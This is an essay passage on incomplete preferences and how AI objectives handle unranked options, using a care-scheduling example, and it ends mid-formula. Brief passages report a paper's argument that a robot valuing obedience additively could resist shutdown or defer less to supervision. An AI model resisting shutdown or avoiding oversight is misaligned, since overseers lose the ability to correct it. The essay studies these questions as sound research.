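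A care scheduler could do the same with plans. Suppose it tossed a coin whenever it could not rank its current plan against a new one. If it received two offers like the lawyer's, it would accept both a quarter of the time (½ × ½ = ¼), leaving the client with a plan plainly worse than her first.

Careers offer some natural protection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who keeps switching between two careers has neither in any worthwhile sense, and someone who has practised law for years may come to care more about what is good in it. Broome doubts that choosing always changes what people value in this way. He suggests instead that a person who chooses law over music has also chosen it over any less successful musical career. She may change her mind later, provided she disowns her earlier decision, and she is not irrational merely because she ends up worse off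 than she could have been.

The lawyer may also escape by looking ahead. Gustafsson accepts that nothing forces her into the second trade, since she could keep the musical career. But he argues that if she knows both offers are coming, she should refuse the first. Accepting it cannot lead to anything she prefers to her present job, and it might lead to something worse. This precaution saves her from the short series of trades, and Gustafsson then uses it to build a longer series that she cannot escape. With invented salaries, the offers are:

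| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law at £59,000 | She hears offer 2 |
| 2 | Law at £58,000 | She hears offer 3 |
| 3 | Music at £40,000 | She hears offer 4 |
| 4 | Music at £39,000 | She keeps law at £60,000 |

She knows all four offers in advance, and she cannot rank any of the legal jobs against either of the musical ones. To decide what to do, she works backwards:

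- At offer 4 she might do either, because she cannot rank music at £39,000 against law at £60,000.
- At offer 3, refusing could therefore leave her with music at £39,000, which is worse than the £40,000 on offer, and could not bring her anything she prefers to it. As a precaution, she would accept.
- At offer 2 she is in effect choosing between law at £58,000 and music at £40,000, so again she might do either.
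- At offer 1, refusing could leave her with law at £58,000 and could not bring her anything she prefers to law at £59,000. As a precaution, she accepts.

She loses £1,000 a year, although she would have kept her whole salary by refusing every offer.

One reply is that she could follow a rule never to accept anything worse than an option she has already refused. At offer 4 she would then reject music at £39,000, because she has just refused it at £40,000. Knowing this, she needs no precautions and can refuse all four offers. Gustafsson answers that the better musical job is gone by offer 4, so her lost chance is a sunk cost, and only the options still open to her should affect her choice.

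Another reply is that she can make a plan and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. Gustafsson examines six versions. Some require people to act against what they prefer at the time, which he considers irrational, and others require them to change their preferences, which he takes as a sign that something was wrong with the original ones. But the lawyer needs only the mildest version, in which a person follows a plan unless they prefer to abandon it. Keeping law at £60,000 never goes against her preferences, since she doesn't prefer music at £39,000. Gustafsson agrees that his argument would fail if rationality required this, but he sees nothing irrational in abandoning the plan at offer 4 for a job she doesn't like less.

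He may be right about that, but she can keep to the plan even if she is not required to, and if she does, she loses nothing. Gustafsson's precaution would have her give up £1,000 a year to avoid a mistake, even when she is certain that she will keep to the plan and avoid the mistake anyway. It is hard to accept that reason demands this. The argument works better as a warning to people, or machines, that forget their earlier choices or settle each one at random. *There are no coherence theorems* makes a related point about the common claim in AI safety that sufficiently advanced agents will satisfy conditions such as completeness. The paper stresses that money-pump arguments, unlike mathematical theorems, depend on substantive assumptions that might be false.

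Remembering past choices is not equivalent to having a complete ranking. If the lawyer starts in law at £59,000, she may refuse music at £40,000. If she starts in music at £40,000, she may refuse law at £60,000. A complete ranking that fitted both refusals would place law at £59,000 at least as high as music, and music at least as high as law at £60,000. It would therefore place law at £59,000 at least as high as law at £60,000, but she prefers the higher legal salary.

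### Choosing between unranked options

People still have to choose when they cannot rank their options. On one widely held view, a choice is justified as long as no other available option is better. The lawyer may then take either career. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) shows that the small-improvement argument is one of three related arguments for incomplete rankings, and that none of them necessarily reveals a problem for rational choice.

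Chang disagrees where options are truly incomparable. She follows Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser in using "picking" for an arbitrary choice between equally good things, such as two identical tins of soup. The shopper's reasons support each tin equally, so picking one is a reasonable response to them. If two options are incomparable, the chooser's reasons don't even establish that either will do, and Chang calls an arbitrary choice between them "plumping". She suggests that people find plumping acceptable because they have in mind rules with a limited scope, such as laws. No law covers how often people brush their teeth, so any number of times is legal by default. But reasons for action apply to everything people do on purpose, so nothing people do on purpose is acceptable by default.

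Raz answers that the lawyer has good reasons for choosing law and good reasons for choosing music, and that either set is enough to justify her. This seems right, but it only lets her explain why she became a lawyer, not why she chose law *instead of* music. Recording an arbitrary choice as a preference is misleading. If a scheduler picks Plan B by tossing a coin and logs the result as what the client wanted, a reward model trained on the log will learn a ranking that the client never made.

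Uncertainty adds a puzzle, due to Caspar Hare. Suppose a coin toss will decide the lawyer's career, and she can choose between two tickets:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket X | Law plus £500 | Music plus £500 |
| Ticket Y | Music | Law |

Both tickets give her an even chance of each career, and Ticket X adds £500 for certain, so it looks better. Yet if the coin lands heads, she cannot rank law plus £500 against music, and if it lands tails, she cannot rank music plus £500 against law. Either way, she cannot say that Ticket X gave her the better result. Hare thinks she should take it anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have not agreed on whether he is right.

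For options on a par, Chang offers an alternative to arbitrary choice. Some reasons, such as the pay and prestige of a legal career, hold whether or not anyone cares about them. Chang calls these given reasons. When they fail to settle a choice, a person can commit to one option and so create a new reason for it, which Chang calls a will-based reason. If the lawyer commits herself to law, the reason she creates still holds when someone offers her the musical career a year later, so her commitment also protects her from trading down.

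Chang holds that people can create reasons by an act of will, but only where given reasons have run out. Without this limit, people might justify any choice they liked. With it, a person cannot make a clearly worse career the right one by committing to it. It is less clear whether one person can commit on another's behalf. A client who commits to life under Plan B may give herself a reason to stay with it, but if a manager or a scheduler picks Plan B for her, it is not obvious that this creates any reason for her.

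Before anyone picks or commits, it helps to check whether the options are really unranked. A client might try each plan for a few weeks, which would help if she doesn't know enough about them. Her family could also ask what the choice is for. Two plans that nobody can rank "overall" may be easy to rank as ways of getting her home from hospital safely, and if that is what matters this month, they don't need to compare the plans further. If she has tried both plans, knows what she wants from them and still can't rank them, more questions will probably only lead her to give the answer the questioner seems to want.

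## Objectives that use limits, priorities or several scales

A scheduler that maximises a weighted sum will rank two care plans even when the client, her family and her care manager cannot. Its designer could instead choose an objective that forbids some outcomes, gives one value priority over the rest, or scores the plans on several scales and ranks one plan above another only when that plan scores higher on every scale.

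### Can one number express every goal?

Much of reinforcement learning assumes the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated in 2004. The hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that an agent receives over time. If this is true, a designer needs only the right reward function.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be conveyed to a learning agent through rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. They found such tasks in each of the three kinds they studied: a set of acceptable ways to behave, a partial ranking of ways to behave, and a partial ranking of sequences of events.

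A problem in home care has the same structure as one of their examples. Suppose a scheduler chooses Ann or Beth for a morning visit and again for an evening visit, and the client wants the same person both times. Sending Ann earns a reward of a₁ in the morning and a₂ in the evening, and sending Beth earns b₁ and b₂. The schedules the client likes score a₁ + a₂ and b₁ + b₂, and the ones she dislikes score a₁ + b₂ and b₁ + a₂. Both pairs have the same total, so the two schedules she likes cannot both score higher than the two she dislikes. Letting the evening's reward depend on who came in the morning solves the problem.

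In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which goals a reward function can express. They treated a goal as a ranking of possible histories and of gambles between them, and proved that a reward function can represent the goal if and only if it meets five conditions. Four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The fifth, which concerns time, is that putting the same first step before two histories must multiply the gap in value between them by a factor of at most 1 that depends only on that step. For example, if one week is better than another by 10 points and the factor for a day in hospital is 0.9, putting that day before each week reduces the gap to 9 points.

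The hypothesis therefore holds for goals that meet all five conditions and no others. If a client cannot rank two care plans, her preferences violate completeness, so no reward function represents them exactly.

Even when a suitable reward function exists, a designer may not be able to find it. Silver, Sutton and two co-authors argued in 2021 that maximising a scalar reward is enough to produce intelligence, and Vamplew and colleagues disputed this in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). In Brennan, Lo and Zhao's summary of the reply (*Alignment by Socialization*, 2026), writing the reward may require designers to know the right trade-offs in advance. A weight of 0.1 points for each percentage point of private care might fit a family's judgments perfectly, but a designer who has to set the weights before the family has compared any plans cannot get that figure from a theorem.

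Changing the form of the objective may not let a system leave options unranked. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways to specify an objective, including logical formulas about what must happen and when. Several can express goals that the others cannot, but all 17 rank every pair of policies.

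### Limits and what they cost

A constraint is a limit that a system must respect while it maximises something else. For example, a designer could tell the scheduler to maximise the number of tasks while keeping at least 95% of intimate care private and consensual ("private care" for short). This rules out Plan A, which has 80% private care, however many tasks it includes.

A limit still implies an exchange rate. Suppose an agency can complete 12 tasks a day for a client if 80% of her intimate care is private, and that the number falls faster and faster as the percentage, p, rises:

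tasks = 12 − (p − 80)² / 75

At 95% she gets nine tasks. The slope of the curve there is 2 × 15 ÷ 75 = 0.4, so tightening the limit slightly reduces the number of tasks at a rate of 0.4 per percentage point. Mathematicians call this rate the constraint's multiplier, and it gives the value of a percentage point in tasks. A system with no limit that maximised tasks + 0.4p would choose the same plan.

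Limits and weights come apart when circumstances change. Suppose a second client lives in a cramped flat where privacy takes more time, so that the divisor in the formula is 25 instead of 75:

| | Limit of 95% | Weight of 0.4 per point |
|---|---|---|
| First client | 95% private, 9 tasks | 95% private, 9 tasks |
| Second client | 95% private, 3 tasks | 85% private, 11 tasks |

The limit fixes the amount of private care, so the number of tasks given up per unit of it varies from 0.4 for the first client to 1.2 for the second, whereas the weight fixes that rate and lets the amount of private care vary. If the client has a right to this level of privacy, the limit is correct, and the multiplier measures the tasks given up to respect the right, not what anyone would sell it for. But if 95% was only a sensible target, the second client loses eight tasks a day to meet a target that nobody set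 with her needs in mind.

When the agency can meet the limit without giving up any tasks, the multiplier is zero. Going from 95% to 97% then adds nothing to the system's objective, even if it would mean giving up only one task a year. If no plan reaches 95%, the limit alone doesn't determine what the system should do.

In reinforcement learning, designers often apply a limit to the average over all possible outcomes, which can produce inconsistent rankings. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example that also works for care plans. Suppose private care must average at least 90%. Plan A has 12 tasks and 80% private care, and Plan B has nine tasks and 95%. Only Plan B meets the limit, so it ranks higher. Now add Plan C, with seven tasks and 100% private care. A coin toss between Plans A and C averages 9.5 tasks and 90% private care, while a toss between Plans B and C averages eight tasks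 and 97.5%. Both tosses meet the limit, so the system ranks the one with more tasks higher. That toss includes Plan A, which the system ranks below Plan B, and the tosses are otherwise identical, so the rankings violate independence.

A limit on every possible outcome would prevent the reversal. But carers fall ill and buses run late, so almost any plan has some chance of falling below 90%. The designer then has to decide what chance is acceptable, which sets another exchange rate.

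### Penalties and prohibitions

A penalty is easier to build into a score than a limit, but a large enough reward can outweigh it. Brennan and colleagues study this problem with a model in which developers copy AI agents that do well. In their example, someone asks an assistant to share a document. Sending it completes the task, and withholding it follows a rule of conduct. An agent that uses fixed weights sends the document with probability:

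1 / (1 + e^−(θ_T u_T − θ_C u_C))

Here u_T is the request's urgency, u_C is the document's sensitivity, and each θ is a weight. If urgency has any positive weight, a sufficiently urgent request makes the agent almost certain to send the document. Brennan and colleagues fitted the weights to a set of invented situations and got 2.18 for urgency and 2.98 for sensitivity. For a document with a sensitivity of 2.5, which the people in the model never want the agent to share, those weights give a 29% chance of sending it when urgency is 3, and more than 99% when urgency is 6. An agent that ignored urgency would avoid this, but it would send documents at most half the time, even when people nearly always want it to.

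They also consider an agent that learns how often people approve of sending each kind of document. Urgency doesn't change this agent's behavior, but later training can. Suppose people have rewarded it 100 times for withholding a type of document, and developers then place it in a test environment that rewards only completed tasks. It will probably send a document of that type at least once in the first 12 requests, and after 100 requests it will send them half the time. This training would not weaken an outright prohibition.

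A prohibition can also be mistaken. Suppose people want the agent to share a document on 5% of occasions. In the model, all copies of the agent face the same situation, and developers keep only those that acted as people wanted. If every copy follows the prohibition, developers discard them all the first time sharing is right, which happens after 20 occasions on average. A group of 100 copies has about a 0.1% chance of lasting 139 occasions under the prohibition, compared with 92% if the copies start without a strong bias and learn.

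Those survival rates are extreme because the model removes every agent that makes the wrong choice. An assistant that wrongly withholds a document once is more likely to annoy someone than to be removed. When Brennan and colleagues let agents that chose wrongly keep some copies, always withholding could be the best policy if sharing was rarely right. The model also assumes that people reward the right conduct.

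They advise prohibiting particular actions where the right conduct is well established and a breach would be very harmful, and letting agents learn from experience elsewhere. This advice is more persuasive than the survival rates. The wording of a prohibition matters too. A rule that carers may never wash a client without spoken consent would protect most clients, but it would leave someone who can no longer speak unwashed.

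### Strict priority

Strict priority also stops a value from being outweighed. The system compares options on the most important value first and considers the next value only to break a tie. Economists call this ranking lexicographic because a dictionary orders words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

If private care has strict priority over tasks, a plan with 95.1% private care and no tasks ranks above Plan B, which has 95% private care and nine tasks. Two plans will seldom have exactly the same percentage of private care, so the number of tasks will rarely affect the choice.

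A designer might try to fix this by treating differences of less than two percentage points as ties, but that can make the ranking go round in a circle. Consider three plans:

| | Private care | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 93% | 9 |
| Plan Y | 91.5% | 10 |
| Plan Z | 90% | 11 |

Plan Y beats Plan X because the two count as tied on privacy and Plan Y has more tasks. Plan Z beats Plan Y for the same reason. But Plan X beats Plan Z because it scores three points higher on privacy.

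A better solution is to give private care priority only up to a set level, such as 95%, and then maximise tasks. Unlike a simple limit, this rule still applies when no plan reaches 95%, because the system gets as close as it can. But below 95%, the system will still give up any number of tasks to raise private care by a tenth of a percentage point.

Strict priority works better for values that are either satisfied or not. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* recommends giving obedience to shutdown instructions priority over every task, because a robot that added the value of obeying to the value of finishing its task would have a reason to resist if the task were valuable enough. When nobody has told the robot to shut down, its options are all equally obedient, so it can choose the one that best advances its task.

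Uncertainty can break those ties. If one way of doing a task carries a slightly lower risk that a future shutdown instruction will fail, a system that applied the priority literally would choose it, no matter how much worse it was in other respects. The same problem arises for the parent who would pay a fixed amount to remove a risk, however small.

### Ranking only when several scales agree

Strict priority still ranks every pair of options. For people who cannot rank two options, economists have a different kind of objective. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, trace the idea to Robert Aumann, who argued in 1962 that forcing people to decide when they cannot choose violates their rationality. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed how to represent such preferences when they lack completeness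 but otherwise meet conditions like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. They replace the single utility function with a set of functions, U:

A is at least as good as B if and only if u(A) ≥ u(B) for every u in U

For gambles, u is the average utility. If some functions in the set favour A and others favour B, the two options are unranked.

Suppose the client's family finds two pairs of weights reasonable. Both give 1 point for each task. The first takes away 0.2 points for each different carer and gives 0.05 for each percentage point of private care, while the second uses 0.5 and 0.1. These are the scores:

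| Weights | Plan A | Plan A with half a task more | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.05 | 14.4 | 14.9 | 13.15 |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 16 | 16.5 | 17 |

The first pair favours Plan A and the second favours Plan B, so the plans are unranked. They stay unranked if Plan A gains half a task a day, whereas if a single score rated the two plans equal, that gain would make Plan A better. With everything else unchanged, Plan A is worse than Plan B if it has 10.75 tasks a day or fewer, better if it has 13 or more, and unranked in between.

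This approach also implies that Ticket X is better in Caspar Hare's puzzle about the two career tickets, because every utility function that values the extra £500 gives that ticket the higher average.

The designer still has to decide which functions belong in the set. Adding functions can remove rankings between plans but never create them. If the set contains every weighted sum with positive weights, one plan ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. The plans that no other plan outranks form the Pareto set. Plan A has more tasks and Plan B is better on the other two attributes, so both are in the Pareto set.

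The system also has to act when no option ranks highest. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that Pareto methods only postpone this problem, because the system must then use a hidden weighting, break the tie arbitrarily or ask a person. Spizzirri is right that something has to settle the choice, but it needn't be a hidden weighting. The scheduler could keep the client's current plan unless another plan beats it under every weighting in the set. The client would then stay on Plan B when offered Plan A with half a task more, and stay on Plan A when offered Plan B. No single weighting fits both decisions, and the rule never moves her to a plan that any acceptable weighting scores lower than her present one. The rule does favour whichever plan she started with, so the first choice needs care.

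### Can a machine recognise a hard choice?

Ruth Chang complained in 2024 that "current technological design makes no room for hard choices", meaning choices between options that are on a par. She proposed that a machine should stop and wait for a person when it faces one. The philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, agrees that AI agents cannot recognise hard choices, but gives a more exact reason and criticises Chang's argument.

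Wang covers all unranked options, whether or not they are on a par. Engineers have two basic ways of pursuing several goals at once, weighted sums and Pareto sets. A weighted sum always makes one option better or the two equal, so it cannot represent them as unranked. A Pareto set can contain both options, but whether it does has little to do with whether anyone can rank them. One shopper might be exactly indifferent between a basket of three apples and four oranges and a basket of one apple and seven oranges, while another shopper cannot rank them. Neither basket has more of both fruits, so the Pareto set contains both baskets for either shopper.

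Pareto sets also include pairs of options that people rank easily, such as a care plan with full privacy and one with no privacy but one extra dusting a year.

Wang rejects another possible signal, the spread of an agent's probabilities, because a 50% chance for each of two actions could mean that the agent lacks information, that the actions are equally good, or that they are unranked.

Language models complicate this account, because a chatbot can describe a dilemma as hard and explain why. Wang replies that the chatbot isn't really making a choice, because it is predicting text rather than weighing goals of its own. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives advice, but less convincing for a language-model agent that sets a care rota, because the agent's output determines which carer visits the client. The client mainly needs the agent to detect reliably when her family has no ranking.

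Wang objects that Chang doesn't specify which kind of AI the argument concerns and assumes that machines must face hard choices because people do. Chang also explains hard choices in terms of reasons for action, although Wang thinks no existing AI system responds to reasons. Waiting for a person is sometimes impossible, so a self-driving car that handed over every hard choice would be dangerous. These objections limit Chang's proposal more than they refute it, since some systems, such as a scheduler that plans a month ahead, have time to wait for an answer.

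### A jury of reward models

Wang's own proposal builds on Wlodek Rabinowicz's idea of permissible preferences, which Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek apply to unranked options. An agent would contain several reward models with slightly different weights. If every model scores the same option highest, the agent prefers it. If every model scores the options equally, the agent is indifferent. If the models disagree, the agent has identified a hard choice. Slightly improving one option will often leave the models in disagreement, as it should when the choice is hard.

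This is an engineering version of a set of utility functions, and the family's two pairs of weights form a jury of two. Engineers already combine models to cope with uncertainty, but they usually assume that one answer is correct. Wang assumes that several sets of weights can be acceptable and that none is closer to the truth than the others.

The choice of jurors is therefore crucial. Ten reward models trained on the same data from different random starting points may disagree because of gaps in the data, but Wang's jurors have to represent trade-offs that people consider reasonable, and someone has to find out what those are. A jury's cutoffs are also sharper than people's judgments. With the two pairs of weights above, Plan A is unranked against Plan B at 12.9 tasks and better at 13. Two plans that differ in several respects will almost never get equal scores from every juror, so the agent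 will hardly ever rate them equally good. Wang offers the design as a concept and did not test it.

Recognising a hard choice doesn't resolve it. Wang discusses a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. He might change what he cared about most by deliberating, and so come to prefer one option. Wang knows of no AI system that can revise its own goals in this way, and doubts that building one would be wise, because its goals might drift from those of the people it serves. For now, an agent that finds a hard choice can ask someone or pick at random.

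### How much harm does a forced ranking do?

If a choice is justified as long as nothing better is available, a system that picks either of two unranked plans has made no mistake. This also holds for a long series of choices. If a family accepts several sets of weights and the system always uses the same one, it will never choose a plan when an alternative scores higher under every accepted set. Keeping the same weights also prevents anyone from leading it into a money pump. Wang adds that ordinary software has made choices for people for decades without recognising hard ones, and that people seem content with this.

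This is a strong defence of forced rankings when little is at stake. Wang would let a coin toss decide between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but would not let it decide what Sartre's student should do.

However, the argument depends on the system's weights being among the acceptable ones, and the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined show why this should not be taken for granted. The argument also covers only one person at a time. Suppose 1,000 clients cannot rank Plan A and Plan B. If a scheduler uses the first pair of weights for everyone, all 1,000 get Plan A, though many might have picked Plan B if asked. None of them gets a worse plan, but the agency has made a personal choice for each of them without their knowledge.

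Forced rankings can also mislead a system about the people who supervise it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* models a robot that can act at once, do nothing, or defer to a person, who can then let it act or switch it off. The robot's objective is to satisfy the person's preferences, which it has to learn from the person's choices. It is always willing to defer to a fully rational person, but has less reason to defer if it expects the person to make mistakes.

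A person who must choose between two options they cannot rank may pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. The paper proves that this person will look irrational to the robot, although they have made no mistake. A form that doesn't let people leave options unranked could therefore make the robot less likely to accept supervision. The proof concerns an idealised robot, and the effect may be small in practice, but the defence of forced rankings leaves out this harm because it covers only the quality of the options chosen.

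### Learning from people who cannot rank

A system can learn which options are unranked only if its training data include that information. Drago and colleagues have people compare two sequences of behaviour and choose one of four labels: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. They note that developers commonly discard a comparison when the person cannot choose, which loses evidence about where values conflict.

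Their model gives each option a separate utility for each objective. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first option's lead over the second on two objectives, such as tasks and privacy. Each label gets a score:

- first better: (δ₁ + δ₂) / 2
- second better: −(δ₁ + δ₂) / 2
- equally good: α
- incomparable: γ |δ₁ − δ₂| / √2 + β

The probability of a label is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the total for all four labels. The numbers α and β reflect how readily the person uses the last two labels, and γ reflects how sensitive they are to conflict between the objectives. Suppose α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1:

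| Lead on tasks, lead on privacy | Most likely label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | First better | 84% |
| 0, 0 | Equally good | 48% |
| 3, −3 | Incomparable | 94% |

A single utility would treat the last two rows alike, because the leads add up to zero in both.

This extra detail makes training harder. In the Bradley-Terry model, the loss, which measures how badly the model fits the data, is a convex function of the gap between two scores, so it has no separate dips in which training can get stuck. Drago and colleagues prove that the loss cannot be convex for every label in any model that has four labels and at least two objectives and behaves sensibly in extreme cases. "Incomparable" has to be the most likely label when the first option is far ahead on tasks and far behind on privacy, and also when the leads are reversed. Halfway between these cases, where the options are level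 on both objectives, "equally good" has to be the most likely label, and a loss that is convex for every label cannot fit this pattern. Their bound on the model's error therefore includes a part that more data does not remove.

The model can also predict that a person cannot rank two options when the objectives merely conflict. If the first option leads by 6 on privacy and trails by 0.1 on tasks, the values in the table give a 77% chance of "incomparable", although most people would find the choice easy. Lowering γ to 0.5 makes "first better" the most likely label, at 63%. Developers therefore need comparisons with lopsided trade-offs in the data to learn how much conflict a person can tolerate before being unable to rank the options.

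Wang doubts that ordinary people can reliably use a label for unranked options, because they would have to distinguish it from indifference and from a lack of information. Training a few experts to do so would leave out everyone else's values. The small-improvement test avoids part of this problem, because a care manager who can't choose only has to compare the plans again after one of them gains half a task. She may still lack information, so the form should also include a question about what else she would want to know.

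Using a language model to fill in missing comparisons is risky. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and an open model, OSS-120B, on questions about people's rankings of various items. The rankings determined the answers to some questions but not to others. The models did much worse on the questions that the rankings didn't settle, and in several settings they almost never said that the answer was unknown.

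The models failed most clearly when comparing bundles of items. Someone who ranks privacy first, a familiar carer second and a hot lunch third may still prefer the carer and lunch together to privacy alone. But all four models nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked single item, even when it held nothing else and the other bundle held 20 items. They rarely mentioned that this was an assumption. A model that labelled care plans this way would give privacy strict priority without any instruction from the family.

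Offering "not enough information" as an answer made Gemini better at spotting unanswerable questions about pairs of items, but Claude began to choose it even when the answer followed from the rankings. Newer models may do better, but the test is still worth repeating on any model that labels preferences. It is worth including both answerable and unanswerable questions, because a model that always declined to rank would pass a test made up only of unanswerable ones.

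## Weighing attributes without money

A jury of reward models needs several reasonable sets of weights, which must come from people. Decision analysts have worked on how to elicit such weights since the 1970s, mostly without asking anyone for a price. In their main method, multi-attribute utility theory, they split a decision into the attributes that matter, score every option on each one, and ask people how much one improvement matters compared with another. *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1976) gives the standard account. In its summary, the publisher promises help with trade-offs between "incommensurable objectives". The term is accurate in the strict sense, because the objectives have no common unit until analysts build one from a person's comparisons.

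The method does not assume that people already have such a unit in mind. Keeney and Raiffa call it prescriptive and address it to "normally intelligent people who want to think hard and systematically" about real problems. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, wanted economists to adopt it for contingent valuation. They accept that people construct many of their values while answering a survey, and conclude that survey designers should help people construct those values instead of trying to uncover existing ones. Someone asked to value a whole wetland with a single figure will probably think of only a few of the things that matter about it, so the designer should first identify everything that matters.

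### Choosing what to measure

The analyst starts with a list of what people want and asks why each item matters. A care agency may want shorter journeys between visits, but only because they leave carers more time with clients. Travel time is then a means to that end, and weighting both would count one benefit twice. *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes a similar overlap at Woodward-Clyde, a group of engineering consultancies that wanted to quantify its goals. Its planning committee dropped the ability to attract shareholder investment as a goal because retained earnings and pay already covered it.

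People also leave important objectives of their own off the list, according to experiments cited in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015). Participants produced fuller lists when researchers showed them general categories and challenged them to add more.

Each end then needs a measure. Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, distinguish natural measures, such as a count of tasks, from proxies, which track something related to the goal, and constructed scales, which analysts write for goals that have no obvious unit. They want every measure to be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, practical and understandable. The share of private care is only an indirect measure of dignity. An agency could construct a more direct scale, such as this invented one:

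| Level | What happens during intimate care |
|---|---|
| 0 | Others can see the client, or carers continue after she objects |
| 1 | The door is closed and she has agreed, but carers hurry her or talk over her |
| 2 | Carers also explain each step and wait until she is ready |
| 3 | Carers also follow her own routine and let her do what she can herself |

The numbers only label the levels. A designer who puts them into a weighted sum assumes that moving from 0 to 1 is worth as much as moving from 2 to 3, and few clients would agree. The analyst should ask the client, who might score the levels 0, 70, 90 and 100. Somebody still has to judge each visit, and a client may hesitate to give a low mark to a carer who is coming back tomorrow.

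Data on proxies are easier to collect, but people tend to give proxies too much weight. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) cites an experiment on pollution control in which people systematically gave too much weight to emission levels compared with the illness that emissions cause.

Even with a simple measure, an unreasonable target can be hard to spot. Woodward-Clyde scored its professional staff 1 for a bachelor's degree, 2 for a master's and 3 for a doctorate, and set 2.25 as the ideal average. Keeney worked out that if a quarter of the staff had only a bachelor's degree, half would need doctorates to reach that average, and on reflection the target seemed too high.

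### When scores can be added

In a weighted sum, an extra task adds the same amount to the score whatever else is in the plan. This matches a person's preferences only if the rate at which she would trade any one attribute for another stays the same when the others change, a condition called preferential independence. An analyst can test for it by asking the same question in different circumstances. Suppose a client who has three regular carers would accept a fall of eight percentage points in private care for one extra task, because she knows the people who wash her. If she would accept a fall of only two percentage points with ten carers a month, no set of weights fits both answers.

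With only two attributes there is no third one to vary, so analysts need a different test. *Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) explains one and gives an example that fails it. Extra space in a house is worth more to a buyer who got the house cheaply and can afford to throw parties there than to a buyer who spent everything on the house and just has more rooms to clean. An analyst therefore can't give extra space a fixed number of points and add them to a score for price.

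Morton's clearest example of a weighted sum failing comes from health. Suppose a weighted sum gave a treatment 1 point for each year of life it added and up to 10 points for the quality of those years. A treatment that added no years would still earn 10 points if any added years would have been healthy. Health economists therefore calculate quality-adjusted life years by multiplying each year of life by a factor for its quality. Four extra years at half of full quality count as two, and zero extra years count as zero.

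Weighted sums must meet a stricter condition when outcomes are uncertain. For example, a client might have to choose between two coin tosses that decide her morning care. The first gives her either a familiar carer and full privacy or a stranger and no privacy. The second gives her either a familiar carer and no privacy or a stranger and full privacy. Both offer an even chance of each good, so any weighted sum gives them the same expected score. A client who dreads a morning with a stranger and no privacy would choose the second, and a weighted sum cannot represent that preference.

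Designers can handle some interactions between attributes by merging them, for example by counting only the intimate care that a familiar carer gives in private. They often use a plain sum anyway. In *Imprecise Swing Weighting for Multi-Attribute Utility Elicitation Based on Partial Preferences*, Troffaes and Sahlin (2017) call the sum's assumptions restrictive and easy to criticise, but note that it is one of the most common forms in practice because it is simple.

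### Swing weights for the care plans

If the client's family has checked that a sum is reasonable, it can set the weights by swing weighting. In its guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, the British government treats this step as the critical element of the method.

The family first agrees on the worst and best levels that a plan might have. It then imagines a plan with the worst level of everything: six tasks a day, ten different carers a month and 60% private care. The analyst asks which single attribute they would most like to move to its best level. They choose private care, so that swing scores 100. They then judge that going from six tasks to 12 matters 80% as much, and going from ten carers to two matters 60% as much. Dividing each score by the total of 240 gives the weights:

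| Attribute | Worst | Best | Swing score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per day | 6 | 12 | 80 | 0.333 |
| Different carers per month | 10 | 2 | 60 | 0.25 |
| Private care | 60% | 100% | 100 | 0.417 |

Each plan gets a share of each attribute's weight according to how far along that attribute's range it falls. Plan A has 12 tasks, eight carers and 80% private care, so it scores 1, 0.25 and 0.5. Plan B has nine tasks, three carers and 95% private care, so it scores 0.5, 0.875 and 0.875.

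Plan A: 0.333 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.417 × 0.5 = 0.60

Plan B: 0.333 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.875 + 0.417 × 0.875 = 0.75

Plan B wins without any mention of money, but the weights still imply exchange rates. A task is worth 0.333 ÷ 6 = 0.056, and a percentage point of private care is worth 0.417 ÷ 40 = 0.0104, so one task is worth about 5.3 percentage points. Having one fewer carer is worth three percentage points. The analyst should tell the family these rates, since they may want to change their scores.

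Troffaes and Sahlin give a definite meaning to a swing score out of 100. A score of 80 for tasks means that the family finds two prospects equally good. The first is a plan that is certain to have 12 tasks and the worst level of everything else. The second offers an 80% chance of full private care with the worst level of everything else, and a 20% chance of the worst level throughout. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utility this way, so it is meaningful to average the scores.

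They also let people give a range instead of a single score. Call the swing scores for tasks and carers t and c, and keep private care at 100. Plan B beats Plan A when:

0.625c + 37.5 > 0.5t

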